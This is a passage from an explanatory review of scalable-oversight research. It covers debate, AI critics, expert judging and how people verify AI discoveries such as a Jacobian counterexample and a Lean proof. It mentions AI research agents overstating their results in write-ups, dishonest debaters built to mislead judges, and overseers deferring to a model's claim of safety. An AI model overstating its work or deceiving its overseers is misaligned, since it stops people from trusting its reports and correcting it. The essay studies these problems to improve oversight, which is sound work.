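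0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75,

which is what they scored. The calculation is somewhat generous, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model as well. For the stories, it gives 72%, five points below the real score, so checking quotations may have helped there.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the conversations and reached a similar conclusion. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second dataset showed a larger difference. The longer conversations may not have caused the mistakes, since people probably ask more about hard questions. But we would expect this pattern if much of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That kind of gain will shrink as models improve, because there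 will be fewer questions that people can answer and the model can't.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a trial on subjects that most participants would not know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions. The model, when asked directly, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, so copying those answers would have scored 75%. Participants were right about 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterward.

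The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of these (38%) right. Given their overall score, they must have rejected about 18% of its right answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they would have had to correct more than half of its wrong answers to match the accuracy of its direct answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deceiving people.

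Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This didn't reliably improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other participants when the AI's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

A second trial gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw the AI's answer and explanation, and knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to research. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, while copying the AI's answers would again have scored 75%.

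Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have helped weaker participants and held back stronger ones, but the evidence for this is slight because the group had only ten people, who were not randomly assigned.

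Participants also rated how likely the AI's answer was to be correct, before and after their research. Research made them more confident in the answer even when it was wrong, and even in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that people who found support for any of the AI's claims became more confident in its conclusion. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." A participant could confirm the AI's translation of the opening words, but both sentences began with those words, so this gave no reason to choose one over the other.

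The trial doesn't fully separate bias from misleading evidence. On questions that fooled the AI, an unbiased person might also have found web pages that supported the wrong answer. To isolate the bias, researchers could have some people do the same research before seeing the AI's answer and compare how their confidence changed.

An overseer may be inclined to believe a model's answer even without seeing it. For example, someone checking whether a powerful model is safe can guess that it will claim to be safe, and may be inclined to believe that claim because the model is usually right about other things.

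Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any oversight method with simply deferring to the AI, which takes no extra effort and is often accurate. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In 2025 they knew of no published trial in which a method had helped human judges do better than they did when a modern frontier model just gave them its answer. Fact-checkers in a later study by Jain and colleagues improved on their AI's accuracy, but by reviewing only the sentences on which it had low confidence.

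Deferring to the model is a hard baseline to beat, but it is useless for oversight. A judge who always agrees with the model will approve even its worst mistakes, and training on that judge's verdicts would only reward what the model already does. If mistakes are dangerous, a method that catches more of them might be worth using even if it slightly lowers overall accuracy.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Two copies of a model defend competing answers to a question. In a common version, they make their opening arguments at the same time, then respond to each other for a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than they do reads the transcript and picks an answer. In the full method, the developers also train the debaters to win.

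Debate assumes that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) explains that honest debaters would then have an advantage, and telling the truth might be the best strategy. Suppose one AI says that a company's 200 pages of accounts are correct, and the other replies that page 143 counts a payment twice. The judge only has to check page 143. *When does debate help a weak judge?* similarly says that the critic turns a large problem into a smaller one that the judge can check.

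The assumption could fail in several ways. A dishonest debater might make an argument with so many steps that its opponent cannot find the mistake, even knowing there is one. An honest debater might be unable to explain how it knows something. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model predicting the next word in a document, which may pick the most likely word from patterns it cannot explain, while a less likely word is easier to justify. Training on debates would then favor the answer that is easier to defend. Debaters can also learn to exploit a bias that judges share.

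Early trials used questions about stories that the judge could not read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters. According to the blog post *debate simulation*, human judges in their trial were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but a stronger single adviser made them less accurate.

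Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate generally beat consultancy, which uses a single adviser. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than on their own. When the model could choose which answer to defend, debate had no consistent advantage over consultancy, because judges did better with debate if the model had chosen the wrong answer and worse if it had chosen the right one.

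Newer trials have tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from either a debate or a single adviser who was right half the time. They were right 70.1% of the time with debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

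*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

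The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with the adviser is less clear. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points higher. Based on the percentages, the groups probably had roughly 80 to 90 people each, so the final gap could easily be due to chance. Even after the debate, more than four in ten judges chose the false statement. A vote weighted by confidence did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

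Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief would carry over to a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the rise was not statistically significant. Wrong positions were also not always harder to defend. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong, though the pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

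Trials of debate with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful advantage for debate over consultancy with AI judges on coding and reasoning tasks. A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports strong evidence in favor of debate on code, logic and mathematics. That version excludes several datasets because many of their machine-generated labels for right and wrong answers were found to be incorrect. Incorrect labels can hide a real benefit because some of the judge's correct verdicts are counted as mistakes.

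*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but in all four games the success rate fell as the system grew stronger relative to the overseer.

### Non-programmers who judged code

Researchers at New York University tried to test debate with a wide gap in skill between the judges and the debaters. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which five people who could not program judged questions about code. They saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and decided which output was right. In some sessions, two AIs argued for opposite answers, and in others, a single AI argued for an answer chosen at random.

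Judges were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot. With the single adviser, they were right ten times out of ten in the first pilot and nine out of ten in the second. The difference is too small to show that debate made them worse, especially since both wrong verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same question. That question involved a function that closely resembled standard code for writing a number in another base. Standard code would turn 8 into 22 in base 3, but this function subtracts where it should divide and returns 222. A reader who recognized the code's purpose would therefore expect 22, the wrong answer.

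The researchers do not regard the trial as evidence against debate. They wanted advisers that could fool non-programmers, to test whether debate would protect the judges, but the AIs were poor liars. One defended a wrong answer about a simple text-matching function by citing its "metaphorical" meaning. Another insisted that 14 is less than 5. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 88% when the adviser argued against it and 66% when the adviser argued for it. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions contained any hint of misleading someone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the honest debaters then made mistakes too.

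The judges also had less of a handicap than the researchers intended. One solved a function by working through it step by step. But they rarely used their search engine, and some searched for variable names, which mean nothing outside the program. Without looking things up, a judge could not catch a debater who invented a consistent but false set of rules for the programming language.

In the reading trials, by contrast, the judges didn't have the text but could understand the right passage once a debater quoted it. The non-programmers already had the whole function in front of them, so they learned nothing new from a quoted line unless someone could also explain it.

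An overseer of a superhuman system could face both problems. If the system wrote a million lines of ordinary code, a programmer could understand any given line but not read them all. Debate could help by pointing to the line that matters, much as it did in the reading trials. If the system's work depended on concepts that no person understood, the overseer would be more like the non-programmers. The high scores in the reading trials are therefore evidence that debate can overcome a lack of time or access, but we can learn little from them about whether it can overcome a lack of skill. The coding trial doesn't show this either, because its dishonest debaters were so unconvincing.

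*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no published work on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated research would produce. It also finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production.

### How well AI critics find the real error

In a 2022 trial by Saunders and colleagues, people who read AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Judging the summaries required no special expertise, so readers could check whether a criticism was fair.

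FindTheFlaws tests AI critics on harder material. It contains solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, along with experts' notes on the errors. The critics had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the error. The table gives the results for graduate-level science questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions accepted | First error identified |
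|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 66% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 58% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 55% | 62% |

The two strongest critics rejected almost every flawed solution, but they also rejected more than 40% of the correct ones. A judge who could not follow the science would have to work out which objections were valid. The critics also often rejected flawed solutions for the wrong reason. Some of these cases may be disagreements about where the first error lies, since even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side, labeled, agreed with the experts on the first error only 74% of the time.

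Errors are especially hard to find when the conclusion is right. In one test, the models read explanations that correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. In 24% of cases, the best model identified the fault an expert had noted, and a second expert did so in 26%. An overseer who checks only the final answer would miss these faults.

The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But some already outperformed the human experts. On medical questions chosen because they were hard for an older model, o3-mini judged 84% of solutions correctly, compared with 58% for a clinician. Clinicians often disagreed about these questions, so a panel might have done better than one person. But if no expert is clearly better than the model, nobody can check the results of a sandwiching experiment.

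### Experts who only rule answers out

Some problems need knowledge from so many fields that no single expert can find the answer. For these, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using many experts' partial judgments to estimate how often an AI is right. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem. The experts don't need to see the AI's answers, so they avoid the confirmation bias described above.

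Each question has K possible answers, and one specialist is responsible for each answer. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the right one. A yes identifies the right answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer. Let A be the AI's true accuracy, and let q be the share of ruled-out answers that the AI avoided. When the AI is right, it always avoids the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having given exactly that answer. So 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

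A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are 400 medical cases with four possible diagnoses each. The specialists will say yes in about 100 cases and no in about 300. If the AI gave the ruled-out diagnosis in 30 of those 300, then q = 0.9 and A = 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The AI's estimated accuracy is therefore about 70%, calculated using only cases in which no one knew the diagnosis. An AI that guessed at random would avoid the ruled-out diagnosis 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives it an accuracy of 25%.

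Ruling out an answer provides less information than identifying the right one. The 300 negative answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 full diagnoses. With K options and an AI of accuracy A, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many negative answers as full ones to get the same precision. That is about four times as many in this example, but 71 times as many for an AI that is right 20% of the time with 16 options. Yin and colleagues ran into this imprecision with a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, where they estimated a model's accuracy at 11% from negative answers and 19% from full ones. On medical abstracts, which had fewer categories, the two estimates were 69% and 70%. They recommend combining negative answers with any positive ones available.

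Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to choose between automatically generated AI workflows, and the chosen workflows outperformed ones that people had designed. The estimates can therefore help improve systems as well as measure them. But they describe average accuracy and don't tell an overseer which individual answers to reject. They also require a list of options that includes the right one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For instance, when a large service fails, the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs.

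No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the judgments from known answers, so every ruled-out option was wrong. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 5% of the diagnoses they ruled out were actually correct, then in the four-option example an AI with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to be 61% accurate, and a perfect AI would appear to be only 85% accurate. The error is larger for the better system because wrongly ruling out the correct diagnosis counts against an AI only if it gave that diagnosis, which a better AI does more often.

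## Recognition of AI results that no human had reached

Researchers could score the judges in the trials above because somebody already knew the right answers. When an AI system discovers something new, nobody has a known answer to compare it with, and people have to decide whether to believe it.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would very rarely play in that position. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, was surprised, and his co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought the move was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had already lost to AlphaGo, said no human would play it but came to find it beautiful. Lee thought for more than ten minutes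 before replying, and he later lost the game.

The commentators could see at once that the move was unusual, but they could not tell whether it was exceptionally good. A move's strangeness was a poor guide to its quality, because in the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo again played moves that baffled commentators, and this time the moves were mistakes.

The result of the second game showed who had played better overall, but not whether move 37 was good. Another 174 moves followed it, and AlphaGo might also have won with an ordinary move in its place. If AlphaGo had lost, people might remember move 37 as a blunder. Stronger Go programs can now evaluate the position, but relying on them means accepting another AI's judgment.

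### A counterexample anyone can check

Some new results take almost no judgment to recognize. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches small regions around each point. Where it isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire map, so no two points can end up in the same place.

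In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's AI model Claude Fable. It can be written as

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both map to (0, 2, 0). A reader can check the two points by hand. At the first, 1 + xy is zero, which leaves u = 0, v = −1 + 3 = 2 and w = 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The determinant takes longer to check by hand, but *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code that verifies the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and note that checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement.

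The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample, but that it is extremely quick to verify. People therefore didn't need to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the result, or rely on the usual signs of serious work. According to Monash Lens, the announcement was a social media post that read "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx".

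The check was so easy partly because the conjecture was false, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all maps of a certain kind. If the conjecture had been true, a proof would have had to cover every such map and could have taken far longer to check.

### An attack that experts had missed

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. A key that used to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would now take about 2⁶⁴.

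A signature scheme has a private key for signing and a public key that lets others check the signatures. Someone can test an attack without understanding it by generating a pair of keys, giving the attacking program only the public one, and checking whether it recovers the private one. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's released code should take about three hours and 42 minutes to run on a 96-core server.

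However, that code works only on HAWK-256, the smallest version. Running the attack on the larger versions intended for use is impractical, so the claim about key strength rests on a calculation that takes expertise to check. Anthropic also announced an attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than an earlier one but would still take far too long to run. A non-expert could therefore verify the HAWK-256 attack by its outcome, but specialists had to check the rest of the announcement.

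HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to look for a mistake in the result, soon accepted it. According to PostQuantum.com, they withdrew the scheme the next day. Although some of the designers work at Leiden University, its *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also presents the weakness as genuine.

The two years of review had been weak evidence that HAWK was secure, because reviewers who find no attack may simply have missed the right idea. Once someone has that idea, demonstrating the attack can settle the question in an afternoon. An overseer who approves an AI's work because nobody has found a fault in it is usually relying on the same weak kind of evidence as the HAWK review.

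### A proof too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish, even though that pace is too fast to understand the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct within about a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checking programs, written independently in different programming languages, then confirmed that every step followed Lean's rules. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these programs accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

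The checkers have to be trustworthy, but that is much easier to establish than the correctness of 17 million lines. An error in one checker would probably not appear in another that different people wrote from scratch. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

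A proof can follow all the rules and still prove nothing of interest. For example, anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it to the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland therefore checked that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The remaining question is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at points whose real part is ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Most people first meet the zeta function as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that the function has no zeros in that region, so a theorem that covered only that region would look like the Riemann hypothesis to a layperson,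 but experts would already know it.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Specialists in number theory and Lean had already vetted this statement before the proof appeared, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Since the statement was older than the proof, nobody could have written it to make the proof work.

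An outsider still has to trust these experts, but only on one short statement instead of 17 million lines. The certificate doesn't show why the hypothesis is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas.

### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, which leaves roughly 400 without it.

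The three withdrawals out of 722 papers (0.4%) reflect only the errors someone found within a day. Most of the papers can't have had a careful reader by then, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many are wrong. If an expert needed a week for each of the 400 papers without checkable code, reading them all would take about eight years of full-time work.

Lean would reject a proof whose conclusion depended on a sign error. But even for the other 45%, someone has to compare each formal statement with what the paper claims. A new or little-known result may have no vetted formal statement, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal version mathematicians had agreed on before anyone proved it. Making this comparison for hundreds of such results is a substantial job, though a much smaller one than checking the proofs by hand.

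### Choosing between research proposals

Many kinds of research have no equivalent of a formal proof or a working attack. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied proposals for AI safety experiments. An AI model wrote 135 of them, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so researchers couldn't raise the measured agreement by persuading their partners.

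Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterward. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, agreement was 68%. This suggests that the researchers had some sense of when they could tell which proposal was better, unlike many of the people in earlier experiments. However, the 68% figure comes from 65 comparisons and was the highest of several conditions, so it may be partly luck.

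Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with an estimated 77% of the resulting 92 choices. The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and none of the others was reliably better than chance.

Even the 60% could be luck. When a model guesses on 92 pairs, its score has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points. If 19 models guessed independently, the best score would average about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability.

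Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. The models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this.

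In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A model that scores below chance may still have judgment, since it could consistently prefer something that the researchers dislike.

Nobody carried out the proposed experiments, so the test measures agreement with researchers rather than success at predicting good research. A model that understood the field better than the researchers might also score badly. The models' known bias is a more likely explanation for their low scores, but the benchmark can't rule out better understanding.

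*IdeaTaste* (2026) faces a similar difficulty. It compared AI-written proposals, based only on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. *IdeaTaste* takes these low ratings as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked.

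That is probably true of most of them, because most unusual ideas fail. But if an AI had a good idea that no human researcher had considered, experts might well expect it to fail too, just as a commentator took move 37 for a mistake. Their expectations are therefore poor evidence on this point, and someone would have to try the ideas to find out.

### Papers by AI researchers

Finished research gives experts more to examine. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a paper on each question. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version. The two versions received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

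The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But many of their objections concerned faults that other readers could check. For example, one agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The agents had also tested their ideas on small datasets that they had built by hand or generated artificially.

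Ordinary peer review might have been less informative than review by the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues describe tests by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the accepted papers.

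The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviewers listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding qualifications to their claims. None of the fifteen rounds of an agent's own reviews ended in acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer who rejected everything would have had the same record, so this result doesn't prove that AI can already recognize weak research.

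These agents were fairly candid about their failures, but other AI systems doing research have been less reliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently developed. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, but the models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could see this because it measured the techniques' performance. An overseer with only the write-ups would have found the overstatement much harder to detect.

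In both studies, people judged work that was worse than the best human work on the same problem. The same was true in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The studies show that experts can reject inadequate research by AI, but not whether they would recognize research better than their own.

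### Results that nobody recognized

We can't use the famous successes to tell how often people recognize good AI results, because we know about only the ones someone recognized. Suppose AI systems produce 100 correct and important results, of which 60 are easy to check and 40 are not. If people recognize all of the easy ones and a quarter of the others, the public record will contain 70 successes, 60 of them easy to check. Someone who studied only this record would find that people had recognized every good result in it. The other 30 would be among the rejected papers and abandoned proposals.

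Mistaken acceptances are also hard to count, because any wrong results in the record of successes will look like the others until someone finds the error. An undetected error is unlikely for the Jacobian counterexample or the Riemann hypothesis, but more likely for a persuasive paper that nobody has tried to reproduce.

Researchers could estimate how much good work goes unrecognized by testing a random sample of the ideas that experts reject. They would need to choose the sample before anyone knew which ideas would succeed, and report the failures too. The AI proposals that experts rated lowest in *IdeaTaste* would be a good place to start, although the experiments could be expensive and most would probably fail.
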